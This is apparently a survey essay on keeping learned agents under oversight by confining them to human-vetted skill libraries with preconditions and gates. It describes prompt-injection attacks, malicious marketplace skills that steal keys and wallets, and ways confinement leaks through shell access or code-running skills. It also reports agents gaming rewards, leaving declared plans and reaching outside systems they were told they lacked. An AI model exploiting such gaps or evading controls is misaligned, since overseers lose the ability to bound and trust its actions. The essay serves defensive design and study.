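# Restricting learned agents to human-vetted skill libraries as an oversight strategy

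## What a vetted skill library is and why it might help oversight

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, choosing each step based on what happened after the last. In most agents today, a machine-learning model makes those choices, and nobody can tell what it will do next by reading its internal numbers. A vetted skill library is one proposal for keeping such an agent under control. People write or collect a set of procedures, called skills, and review each one. The model, called the *controller*, can only pick the next skill and fill in its inputs. Each skill has a *precondition*, a statement that must be true before the skill may start. A separate component, the *gate*, checks the precondition before each call and blocks the call if it does not hold. The appeal is that reviewers can study a few dozen procedures in a way that they cannot study the model.

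A hypothetical agent that pays a company's invoices might have six skills. `read_invoice` extracts the supplier, amount and due date from a document. `match_to_order` finds the matching purchase order. `ask_supplier` sends the supplier a question and waits for the reply. `update_supplier_details` changes the address or bank account on file. `schedule_payment` puts a transfer in the bank's queue, and `refer_to_person` hands the case to an employee. For a routine invoice, the controller reads it, matches it and schedules the payment. The ordered record of those calls, with their inputs and results, is the *trace*. The controller never writes a bank instruction itself and can only call `schedule_payment`, which the gate can block.

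### Options and skills

The older vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each time step the agent perceives the *state* of its surroundings and chooses an *action*. One step later the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state. For the invoice agent, the state would cover the inbox, the order book and the ledger. A *primitive action*, the smallest act the system can perform, might be a single database write, and the reward might be one point for each correct payment made on time. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This sum doesn't depend on how the agent obtained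 the reward unless someone built that into the reward, which is why there is interest in restricting the agent from outside.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended this picture from single actions to courses of action, which they called *options*. They defined an option as a triple (I, π, β). The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option, and the policy π chooses actions while it runs. After each action, the environment moves to a new state s′. The termination condition β gives the probability β(s′) that the option ends there; otherwise, π chooses another action. In one of their examples, opening a door, I contains the states with a door present, π is a policy for reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and β tests whether the door is open. When an option ends, a higher-level policy, which corresponds to the controller,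 selects the next one.

Sutton and colleagues used the initiation set to limit the states for which an option's policy must be defined, though it can look like a safety device. For example, a routine that docks a robot with its battery charger need only work where the charger is in sight. Designers can also drop the restriction. In *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, Xu and Fekri (2021) trained a two-level agent whose upper level could act only by choosing among learned options, and they let every option start in every state. Primitive actions also count as options that last exactly one step. An agent's set of options can therefore include all its primitive actions, in which case the options may speed up learning but don't restrict what the agent can do.

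Agents that run on large language models have brought the idea back under the name of skills. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"), analysed 65 papers and defined an agentic skill as S = (C, π, T, R). Set beside the option, with `ask_supplier` as the example, the parts line up like this:

| | Option | Agentic skill | `ask_supplier` |
|---|---|---|---|
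| When it may start | I, a set of states | C, a yes-or-no test on the agent's observations and goal | The invoice matches no order |
| How it acts | π, a policy over actions or other options | π, which may be written instructions, code, a trained model or a mixture, and may call other skills | Write to the address on file, then look for a reply every hour |
| When it stops | β, a probability of stopping | T, a test on observations, history and goal | A reply arrives, or five days pass |
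| How a caller invokes it | No counterpart | R, a name, a list of inputs and a type of output | Invoice and question in, reply out |

Jiang and colleagues justify each of the four parts by describing what would be missing without it. Without C, the skill does not specify when it applies. Without T, a caller cannot determine when to resume. Without R, no program can call the skill by name, and without π, there is nothing to run.

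An option's initiation set refers to the state of the world as the theory defines it, but C refers to what the agent has observed, which may be wrong. C also tests whether the skill is appropriate to the goal at hand, so it is closer to a test of relevance than of permission. In practice, many systems compute a score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold.

A skill differs from a tool, which is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. The bank's transfer function is a tool, while `schedule_payment` is a skill that runs several checks, calls the transfer function, and then confirms the outcome. A skill also differs from a plan, which is the agent's breakdown of the task in a particular session ("read the invoice, find the order, query the price"). A plan may select skills, but it usually disappears afterwards. A reviewer can examine `schedule_payment` once, before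 anyone uses it, but can't review a plan in advance because the agent only produces it once it is at work.

### The contract

Neither definition includes what the skill will have achieved when it stops. R covers the output's type, but a function can return the right type after paying the wrong firm. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses six parts instead of four. It separates the condition that triggers a skill from the preconditions that the environment must meet, and it includes the skill's intended effects. Preconditions and effects together make a *contract*, meaning that if the preconditions hold at the start, the intended effects hold at the end. For `schedule_payment`, whose inputs are an invoice, an order, an account, an amount and a date, the contract could read as follows.

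Precondition, every line of which must be true at the start:

- The company has not paid this invoice, and no payment for it is waiting in the bank's queue.
- `match_to_order` has linked the invoice to this order, the supplier is the same on both, and an employee approved the order.
- The amount equals the amount on the invoice, does not exceed the unpaid balance of the order, and is at most €10,000.
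- The account is the one on file for the supplier.
- The date is a banking day no later than the due date.

Promised result:

- Either exactly one transfer of that amount, to that account, on that date, stands in the bank's queue, the ledger shows the invoice as scheduled, and the order's unpaid balance has fallen by the amount; or the skill reports failure and the queue, ledger and order are as they were.
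- Nothing else has changed.

An invoice for €12,000 fails the precondition, and the controller's remaining move is `refer_to_person`.

The form is more than fifty years old. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a planning program for a mobile robot, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) set out its operators for a small world of rooms and boxes. To go through door d from room r1 to room r2, the robot must be in r1 and d must connect the two rooms; afterwards the planner deletes the robot's old location from its model and adds the new one. The 1972 system could also generalise a finished plan and store it for reuse as a "macro action" with its own precondition, which makes the system an early ancestor of the skill library. The planner used these preconditions to search for a plan, and they applied to its model, while separate routines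 moved the actual robot. An earlier technical note, also titled *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), explained that the planner would assume that anything an operator did not mention stayed the same. A reviewer of payment software cannot assume that, and "nothing else has changed" is probably the hardest line in the contract to check.

Options, introduced in 1999, and related schemes such as hierarchical abstract machines extended the idea to learned behaviour. The safety argument came later, when *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent with open-ended goals. A translation service, for example, finishes its task once it has returned the translated text. Drexler argued that stable products with a specific purpose are well suited to extensive testing before release, and that a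 system can be transparent even when its components are opaque, if people control each component's resources and communication channels. The argument concerns architecture and was not tested experimentally, and Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a topic for further study. The proposal also requires less of reviewers than a vetted library does, because a service's internal workings can remain opaque.

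### Closed and open libraries

Today's tool-using agents are much more likely to have packaged skills than to be confined to them. A library is *closed* if it is the agent's only way to affect the world, and *open* if the agent can also act without it. The invoice agent has a closed library. If it also had a command line with access to the bank, the library would be open, and the agent could bypass the six skills, their contracts and the gate, even though none of them had changed.

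The "agent skills" that companies have offered since 2025 are usually open. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, designed the format for general-purpose agents that already had code execution and a file system, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). It made the format an open standard in December 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Barry Zhang of Anthropic recalling the discovery that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (bash is a command line). OpenAI's version is compatible with the standard. OpenAI's *Skills* describes bundles of files for use in shell environments, and Guo's *Shell + Skills + Compaction* pairs them with a container in which the agent can install software and run scripts, with controlled internet access.

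In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill's author can use a field called `allowed-tools` to list tools that the agent may use without asking the user. The field doesn't restrict the agent to those tools, since "every tool remains callable", according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Loading a skill can therefore remove a human check. Users can also bar the model from starting a particular skill, such as one that deploys software. If the model tries anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and instructs the model not to reproduce the steps another way, but only the block is enforced. Claude Code also has stricter limits. A skill can remove named tools while it is active, and deny rules in the permission settings can block a tool whether or not a skill is active.

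A user could in principle close the library with deny rules, but the way these skills are written makes that difficult. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a folder containing one text file, with a name, a description of up to 1,024 characters and instructions in any form. It has no field for a precondition that a program could check or for a promised result. Some skills include scripts, but many consist of instructions that the model reads and carries out with its general tools, so removing the tools disables those skills too. To close the library, someone would have to write each skill as a program that contacts the bank itself, and permit the agent only to start those programs. Badhe and colleagues propose that a skill should activate only if its declared tools fall within the permitted set. This restricts the skill but doesn't limit what the agent can do when no skill is running.

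When researchers in recent studies report that skills changed the behaviour of an agent with a command line, they have measured the effect of guidance the agent could ignore.

### The argument for oversight

Suppose the company wants to ensure that no invoice ever has more than one payment, a property we can call P. If P is true when the agent starts work, and every skill keeps P true throughout its run whenever its precondition holds at the start, then P stays true for any number of calls. This holds regardless of which skills the controller picks, in what order, or what it learned in training. The strongest benefit of a vetted library is that reviewers can establish something about the behaviour of a model they cannot read, in this case by examining six procedures.

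The wider case for the library as a means of oversight rests on five premises:

1. The agent can act only through the library.
2. Reviewers have judged each skill correctly.
3. The gate measures the world correctly.
4. The sequences of calls that the gate permits are acceptable.
5. People can follow the trace.

Each can fail while the others work. An agent with command-line access can send a second transfer without using a skill. A reviewer can approve a version of `schedule_payment` that repeats its request when the bank is slow to answer, and so pays twice. Badhe and colleagues rate agentic skills as only partly verifiable before use, while they rate tools with typed inputs and fixed workflows as verifiable. Hostile authors make review harder. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into one marketplace. The gate may search the ledger for an invoice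 number and find no earlier payment because the supplier billed the same delivery under two numbers.

A sequence of skills can go wrong even when no single skill is at fault. For example, someone posing as a supplier writes in with new bank details. The controller calls `update_supplier_details`, and later `schedule_payment` sends the money to the account on file. If the contract for changing details requires only a written request, the company pays a fraudster even though both contracts and P hold.

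A trace made up of named calls ought to be easier to read than a stream of database writes, and researchers have tended to assume that it is. Xu and Fekri presented their two-level agent as making learned behaviour understandable to users, but the experimental gain they reported was 30 to 40 per cent in data efficiency, which doesn't show whether users understood the behaviour better. An employee with a thousand traces to review may not notice the one in which the account changed shortly before the payment.

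A guarantee requires every premise except the readable trace to hold without exception. The proof about P depends on closure, correct contracts and correct measurement. The premise about sequences covers the gap between P and what the company wants, since nobody manages to write down every property they care about. If those four premises hold, the bad outcome cannot occur, whether or not anyone is watching. The readable trace belongs to the case for reducing risk, because in practice something will get through, and a person who understands the record can then stop the agent and repair the damage.

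Risk reduction also doesn't require the other premises to hold fully. Mostly sound skills and a mostly accurate gate should prevent many ordinary mistakes, even in an open library, provided the agent uses the library most of the time. How many is an empirical question, and average error rates can mislead. Occasional gaps do little harm when the controller's errors are random, but training pushes the controller toward whatever earns reward, and gaps can do much more harm once it learns where they are. If the gate is wrong in one state out of a hundred, and calls from that state earn high reward, the controller may learn to reach that state more often, and the share of actual calls that go wrong can rise far above one per cent. Likewise, an agent that rarely uses a command line may learn to use it often if doing so earns more reward.

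## How a learned controller is confined to the library

In a closed library, the controller only names a skill and gives its inputs. An ordinary program, the *executor*, does everything else. Suppose the invoice agent has just matched an invoice for €4,200 to an order. Its next decision goes as follows.

1. The executor puts together an observation: the task, the result of the last call and usually the trace so far.
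2. It lists the skills that may start now. The list leaves out `update_supplier_details`, because no supplier has asked for a change.
3. The controller picks `schedule_payment` and fills in the invoice, order, account, amount and date.
4. The gate checks the precondition with those inputs in place. If the account differs from the one on file, the call ends here.
5. The skill runs until its stopping rule ends it, while the controller waits.
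6. The executor writes the call and its outcome into the trace and passes the outcome back to the controller as part of the next observation.

The gate in step 4 is needed as well as the list in step 2 because some skills take inputs. The amount of a payment, for example, can't be checked until the controller supplies it. For an option, which takes no inputs, the gate would only repeat the list's check of the initiation set. The gate also blocks a controller from running a skill that isn't on the list. If the controller is a small neural network with one output per skill, the executor can prevent this earlier by setting the probability of every ineligible skill to zero. But a language model writes text, and it can write the name of a skill that isn't on the list.

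### The learning rule for options

A controller can learn from experience which eligible option to choose. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, o), of the total discounted reward it will collect if it starts option o in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. When the option ends, the controller corrects the estimate by a rule that Sutton and colleagues took over from earlier work on decisions of varying length:

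Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here k is the number of time steps the option lasted, s′ is the state in which it ended, and r is the discounted sum of the rewards received during the option, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ. The maximum is over the options o′ that may start in s′, and γᵏ discounts it for the k steps that have passed. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. With k = 1, the rule is ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for single actions.

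Suppose `ask_supplier` lasts three steps, each step of waiting gives a reward of −0.1, and γ is 0.9. Then r = −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 = −0.271. If the best option after the reply has an estimated value of 1, the bracket is the difference between −0.271 + 0.729 = 0.458 and the old estimate. With an old estimate of 0.2 and a step size of 0.5, the new estimate is 0.329.

The maximum is taken only over eligible options, so the learned values never depend on a call that the initiation sets rule out. Under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the estimates converge to the best result obtainable with the given options, which may be worse than what primitive actions would allow. However, the rule does not refer to any contract, so the controller can also learn to use anything the reviewers permitted by mistake.

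The rule also assumes that the controller waits for each option to finish. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, calls this call-and-return. Sutton and colleagues showed that a controller can do better by interrupting an option as soon as another looks more valuable. But a vetted skill's contract covers only runs that reach the skill's own stopping point. If the controller interrupts `schedule_payment` after the bank has accepted the transfer but before the ledger records it, the invoice still looks unpaid. A designer who wants to allow interruptions has to specify where in each skill they are safe, and reviewers have to check those points as well.

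### Partial programs

When people supply only a library, the controller decides the entire order of the skills. People can instead write most of the program and mark the few places where the controller should learn what to do. *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) formalizes this idea as the *hierarchical abstract machine*. Each machine is a small flowchart with four kinds of state. An action state performs a primitive action, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, and a stop state returns control to the caller. A choice state has several possible successors, and the agent learns only which of them to choose.

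Their example was a robot in a maze of corridors with about 3,600 states. The robot could move in four directions, and one move in five went off to the side. The top machine chose a direction. A machine for that direction then followed the corridor, and when it met an obstacle it chose among four routines, two that backed away and two that followed the wall. Simulated sonar ruled out pointless choices, such as setting off north with a wall directly to the north, which in effect gave the robot an eligibility list.

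Parr and Russell proved that a learner can ignore everything between choice states. Combining the original problem with the machine gives a smaller problem that contains only those states, and its best solution is the best behaviour the machine allows. The learning rule is nearly the same as the one above, but the state also includes the position in the flowchart. In the experiment, this learner needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning took 9,000,000 to reach, and ordinary Q-learning still did less well than this learner after 20,000,000. When the program had a full model of the maze and could plan instead of learning by trial, it took 866 seconds to build the smaller problem and 185 to solve it, together a little under a quarter of the 4,544 seconds needed to solve the original.

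The robot could move only through the machines, so they were a closed library. The experiment measured speed, which Parr and Russell themselves say reflects the knowledge people put into the machines. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums up the method as structure that "can reduce search but may bias learning". For oversight, it is more useful that a reviewer can identify every point where learning decides something.

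Such machines were laborious to write, so *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) added features of ordinary programming languages: inputs, memory, interrupts that pause a routine, and aborts that end it. The paper tested these on a robot that delivered mail, patrolled four places for occasional rewards, recharged its battery and cleaned its camera lens. The program needed 9 machines instead of the 63 required by the older notation, mostly because one routine with a direction as its input replaced a separate routine for each direction. It left 7,816 choice points, compared with 38,400 states in the original problem. Both versions allow the same behaviour, but the smaller one is much easier for a reviewer to read.

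In that paper, the designers meant the robot to patrol whenever there was no mail, but the rewards favoured waiting in the mail room. A routine called Nav was supposed to take the robot to a given destination by a route it learned, and the agents learned to use Nav to stay where they were. This library was also closed, and the agents broke none of its rules. A trace that recorded only calls and inputs would have shown a robot on its way to a patrol point. Andre and Russell tightened the program so that Nav had to take the robot to its destination, and the agents then earned less reward, as expected. Writing Nav's intended result into a contract would not have been enough either, unless something checked that the robot arrived.

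### Three patterns for language models

The main worry with language models has been *prompt injection*, in which the model follows text planted in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, as if its user had written it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to limit the damage by restricting the agent. Three of them give a controller progressively more freedom.

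The *action-selector* pattern leaves the model the least freedom. The model turns a request into one or more predefined actions and never receives what they return, so text planted in the returned data cannot influence it. A customer-service agent, for example, might fetch a link to the last order or point the customer to the password settings. The pattern does not prevent the model from picking the wrong action, and it does not work for the invoice agent, because each of that agent's decisions depends on the result of the previous call.

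In *plan-then-execute*, the model writes a list of calls before it reads any outside data, and results can then supply values the plan left open. If asked to send today's schedule to the boss, the agent plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, also recommend giving the executor access only to the tool it needs at each step, so that an agent adding up costs with a calculator has no access to an email function.

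A fixed plan does little to restrict an agent if the plan's steps are general tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a desktop assistant that commits to two shell commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could still get the assistant to look for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive without departing from its plan.

*Code-then-execute* lets the model write a whole program, with branches and loops, before it sees outside data. The program can pass untrusted text to another model that has no tools. Outside data regain some influence, because the program's path depends on what it finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the pattern to agents that operate a computer by screen and mouse. The plans averaged about 41 calls and 40 branches, against 5 and 4 on a benchmark of text-based tasks, and roughly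 half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. Outsiders could not add steps, but they could affect which of the prepared branches the program took by altering what appeared on the screen. The actions were mouse clicks and keystrokes, which are not a vetted library. A click may log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer, so nobody can write a contract for clicks in general.

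One large advantage of writing the plan as code is that other software can check it before anything runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a finite set of states and transitions and labels each value by its source. A model checker, a program that explores every path through such a structure, then tests rules such as the requirement that untrusted data never influence the recipient or amount in a call that sends money. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the model tries to repair the plan. The method treats loops cautiously, so it rejects some safe plans.

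A rule that strict would stop the invoice agent from working, since the amount always comes from a document that an outsider wrote. The designers would have to trust any amount that passes `match_to_order`, and the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the matching.

The invoice agent has more freedom in one respect than any of the three patterns allows. It chooses each skill after reading the previous result, so text in an invoice can influence what it does next. The closed library limits which actions it can take at that point. This restriction is separate from the one the patterns impose, and a cautious designer could use both by having the controller commit to a sequence of vetted skills before it opens the invoice.

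### Enforcement outside the model

All of this depends on a program that makes the model follow the structure. It is easier to describe the structure in the prompt and ask the model to follow it, but the agent may then loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition, all failures that *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents depart from a plan. Three language models each declared a plan and then worked in the usual way, one step at a time, with the plan visible to them. On three benchmarks (household tasks, web tasks and software bugs), most of the models' averages for keeping the declared order were between 22 and 45 per cent of runs, and one model's average on software bugs was only 12 per cent. On a fourth benchmark, also of web tasks,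 the range was 42 to 68 per cent. The models kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 5 to 21 per cent of plans with six or seven.

These figures are rough, because a rule-based program judged whether each run followed its plan, and it agreed only modestly with human judges, as the judges did with each other (a kappa of about 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Leaving a plan is also not always a mistake, since the first plan may have been bad. But in most of these runs, a person who approved the plan would have approved one that the agent did not follow.

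Oota and colleagues also built executors that impose the declared structure. These preserve the order of steps by construction, so there was no adherence to measure. The largest gain in success, from 0.48 to 0.92 on the household tasks, comes from an executor that tries several plans and keeps the best outcome, so it is weak evidence about the effect of enforcement alone. An executor that carries out one fixed plan is the closer comparison. It scored 0.56 against 0.48 for one model, 0.55 against 0.54 for another and 0.52 against 0.15 for the third. The study concerns the order of steps and did not test a closed library, since the agents had the same actions available with and without an executor.

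Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a general argument for enforcement in *LLM-as-Code*. If a model has to decide at every turn whether to continue a loop, each decision carries some chance of error, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of decisions. At 99 per cent reliability per decision, a run of 100 decisions comes out entirely right about 37 per cent of the time. By contrast, a loop in ordinary code runs the stated number of times. Their design is the closest current relative of the partial programs of the 1990s, in that the program controls execution and calls the model at marked points. Their agent succeeded on 86.8 per cent of tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, compared with 72.1 per cent for the same model on the public leaderboard. The two set-ups differ in more than the control of loops, so some of the gain may come from those other differences.

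At each marked point, however, Qi and colleagues let the model use any tool. Their program can therefore guarantee that a check takes place, but it can't rule out other actions, which a closed library has to do.

Confining a controller to the library requires a boundary that it cannot cross, whatever it writes. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* describes one for cloud agents. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose network carries its traffic only to a single gateway, which controls the tools it can reach and the inputs it can give them. If the gateway enforces a limit of one refund per order, at no more than the purchase price, an overseer can work out the most the agent can refund without knowing what the model was thinking. Brooker works at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a gateway, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. The article's sample policy is simpler than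 this rule and checks only who is calling and that the amount is below 500. To enforce "one refund per order", a gateway has to store a record of earlier refunds or look them up. In the same design for the invoice agent, `schedule_payment` holds the bank password, and the process running the controller has neither the password nor a network route to the bank.

A programming language can also confine the agent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it can have on the outside world. A type checker rejects any program that goes beyond the approved operations before it runs. In the paper's example, the agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from a particular database. With a general code interpreter, the agent could write an invented entry straight to the file.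 Giving it only a few fixed tools would prevent this, but would also stop it from sorting or filtering the entries with code. In the typed version, the agent can compute freely, but the function that writes to the file accepts only values of a special type, which only the database function can produce.

This design lets the agent calculate freely within a closed library, and a skill can use the special type to refuse inputs that the agent made up. `schedule_payment` could likewise accept only an account returned by a lookup in the supplier file. Zhou and colleagues tested a version for a workplace chat system and simulated the worst case by making parts of the agent obey planted instructions. With each of four models, the system resisted the attack in all 735 runs when the policies were on, compared with 425 to 621 runs when they were off. The agents also completed fewer tasks with the policies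 on, a drawback discussed in a later section.

Rules that compare shell commands with a list of forbidden patterns make a much weaker boundary. As Zhou and colleagues point out, many differently written commands can have the same effect, and the rules match only the text of a command. Removing the agent's access to the command line avoids the problem.

### Where the confinement leaks

Even a sound boundary lets through any input the skills accept. For example, `ask_supplier` takes a free-text question, so the controller could use it to send the supplier a competitor's prices or to promise payment by Friday, and every such message would be a valid call to a vetted skill. The library restricts who receives the message but not its content. Text planted in an invoice can also end up in the message, as the calendar entry did in the email to the boss.

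The remedy is to narrow the input. For example, `ask_supplier` could accept only an order number and one of five standard questions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to a model that reads untrusted files, by allowing it to return only yes or no, or one of a few categories. A malicious file can then cause the model to misclassify it, but can do little more. The drawback is that the agent can't ask any other questions, so designers will be tempted to add a field for comments.

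A skill that runs code weakens the restriction much more. For example, someone might add `run_analysis`, which takes a script and returns a table, so that the agent can total the month's invoices. Reviewers can read every line of that skill and learn almost nothing about what it will do, because the script determines its behaviour. If the script can reach the bank or the ledger, the agent is no longer confined to vetted actions, even though the library has grown only from six skills to seven. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that answers questions from a database and draws charts with Python. They recommend running the Python in an isolated environment with only the connections it needs, and they note that information can still leak through the analysis and the charts. Skills that evaluate spreadsheet formulas or accept raw database queries have the same defect but are less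 conspicuous.

The boundary may also be missing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, told that they had no internet access, gained unauthorised access to real outside systems because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Saying in a prompt or design document that a library is closed does not close it, so someone has to test for ways out using the controller's own access, and test again whenever the configuration changes.

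### How much choice is left

Even if a controller cannot act outside the library, a small library permits a great deal of behaviour. Six skills over ten decisions allow 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sequences. A reviewer reading one per second without a break would need almost two years to read them all. If each skill had 100 possible inputs, there would be about 6 × 10²⁷ sequences.

The gate removes many of these sequences, since a payment can't come before a match, but it is better to check situations than to count sequences. Suppose six yes-or-no facts describe everything that matters about an invoice, such as whether the agent has matched it and whether a payment is waiting. There are then at most 64 situations, and with six skills at most 384 combinations of situation and skill to check, however long the agent runs. Model checkers use this approach. *TraceFix* (2026), which checks how several agents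 coordinate, treats each decision by a model as a free choice and explores every branch, including those a particular model would almost never take. Like the argument about double payments, the result holds for any controller, but it covers only the facts that someone thought to include, and the wording of a question to a supplier is probably not among them.

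## What reviewing a skill can and cannot establish

Vetting a skill means checking its contract, which computer scientists write as {P} skill {Q}, a notation derived from Tony Hoare's 1969 work on program correctness. Here P is the skill's precondition, not the earlier property about double payments, and Q is its promised result. Reviewers have to establish once that running the skill when P holds produces Q, and the gate has to establish that P holds before every call.

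The claim covers only runs that start with P true and eventually stop. A routine that waits forever for the bank therefore satisfies any contract, so reviewers have to insist on a time limit separately. Reviewers can make almost any skill easier to approve by tightening P, but this moves the difficulty to the gate. If P is never true, every skill counts as correct, but none can ever be used.

### One skill in three forms

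A company could build `match_to_order` in three quite different ways under the same contract. The precondition P is that the agent has read the invoice. The postcondition Q is that the skill has either returned the order the supplier is billing for or reported no match, and has changed no records.

The first version is a dozen lines of code. It looks up the order number printed on the invoice and returns that order if the supplier is the same and the amount does not exceed the unpaid balance. Otherwise it reports no match. A reviewer can read every branch and confirm that the code calls only functions that read data. A handful of tests covers the branches, and the same invoice and order book always give the same answer. It is also easy to prove that, for every possible invoice, a returned order has the printed number, the right supplier and enough unpaid balance, because the code returns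 an order only after all the comparisons have succeeded.

But that is weaker than Q. If the supplier types 4471 instead of 4417, and both are open orders with that supplier, the code can return the wrong order even though the proof is valid. Nobody can write "the order the supplier is billing for" as a condition on database fields, so the proof covers a substitute condition. The proof also assumes that the lookup function returns the right record.

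The second version is half a page of instructions telling a language model to compare the goods as well as the amount and to allow for typing errors, so it might catch the mistake. A reviewer who reads the instructions learns what their author asked for, which may differ from what the model does. Jiang and colleagues conclude that code supports static analysis (checking a program without running it), unit testing and isolated execution, while natural-language skills resist all three. That seems too strong for testing, since reviewers can run the instructions on thousands of invoices, although the results then apply only to one model with one set of tools. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of a public skill registry, points out that identical skill text can carry different powers on different hosts. No current method can prove Q from the text.

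The third version is a neural network, trained on past invoices, that scores every open order and returns the highest-scoring one if its score passes a threshold. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from its weights, as a later section explains, but can still read the code around the network and examine the training data. Proof tools can establish narrow facts about small networks, for instance that a one-cent change in the amount never changes the match within some range. They cannot establish that the network returns the right order, so approval rests almost entirely on tests.

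A designer can also combine the forms by having the model or the network propose an order and a few lines of ordinary code reject it unless the supplier is the same and the balance is large enough. The proof then covers those two conditions regardless of what proposed the order, and tests only have to check whether it is the right order from that supplier. When a skill has to contain something learned, this is probably the most useful change a reviewer can ask for.

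### What a clean test run shows

Suppose the reviewers run the skill on 3,000 invoices and it makes no mistakes. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.001 and lower when p is higher. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, n clean trials give an upper bound of roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

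At 1,000 calls a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means one failure a day. The reviewers would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that the skill fails less than once a year. A single failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble later use. If the 3,000 invoices come from 20 suppliers, each with one template, they are weak evidence of how the skill handles a new layout. The company doesn't control which invoices arrive. A fraudster who finds one invoice that the skill mismatches will send more like it, and on those the failure rate may be close to 100 per cent. Further training of the controller can also change the mix of invoices the skill receives.

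### What marketplace reviews have found

Most evidence on review at scale comes from public registries of agent skills. Skills in these open libraries seldom state the result they promise (Q), so reviewers usually can't check it. Instead, they look for violations of the condition "nothing else has changed", such as a skill that copies passwords while formatting a spreadsheet.

The attack with nearly 1,200 malicious skills, mentioned earlier, hit ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. Security researchers discovered it within weeks of the registry's launch. Jiang and colleagues report that twelve accounts published the skills and that one of them published 677. The skills stole API keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which they could reach because OpenClaw ran skills with the agent's full system permissions. The registry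 at first had no signing, dependency audits or automated scanning, so the incident is better evidence of what can happen without review than of how well review works. OpenClaw afterwards arranged for VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines, to scan published skills and rescan them daily.

The security firm Snyk found at least one flaw in 36.8 per cent of the skills it audited. Jiang and colleagues later repeat this figure as the share of malicious skills, but it also counts skills with careless mistakes, such as an access key left in a file. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13.4 per cent of the skills in the same audit had critical flaws.

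Automated scanners now do most of the reviewing. Xiong and Zhang checked ClawHub's three scanners against human judgement. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output, and flagged any skill that raised a concern deserving human review, whether or not it seemed malicious. Across the registry, the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings covered by all three. The human judges would have flagged about 24 per cent of the skills in the audited pool that no scanner flagged.

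Two further evaluations used skills that other researchers had labelled. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. They also built a system that runs each skill in an isolated environment and has a language model assess its behaviour together with its text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined 13 public collections into a benchmark of 9,740 skills. They trained simple text classifiers on some collections and tested them on others.

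| Evaluation | Scanner | Bad skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang | Language-model scanner | 61% | 19% |
| | Static analysis | 22% | 5% |
| | VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco's scanner, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| | Their own system | 85% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Best text classifier, unfamiliar collections | 96% | 62% |
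| | Cisco's scanner, only serious alerts count | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| | SkillFortify | 25% | 50% |

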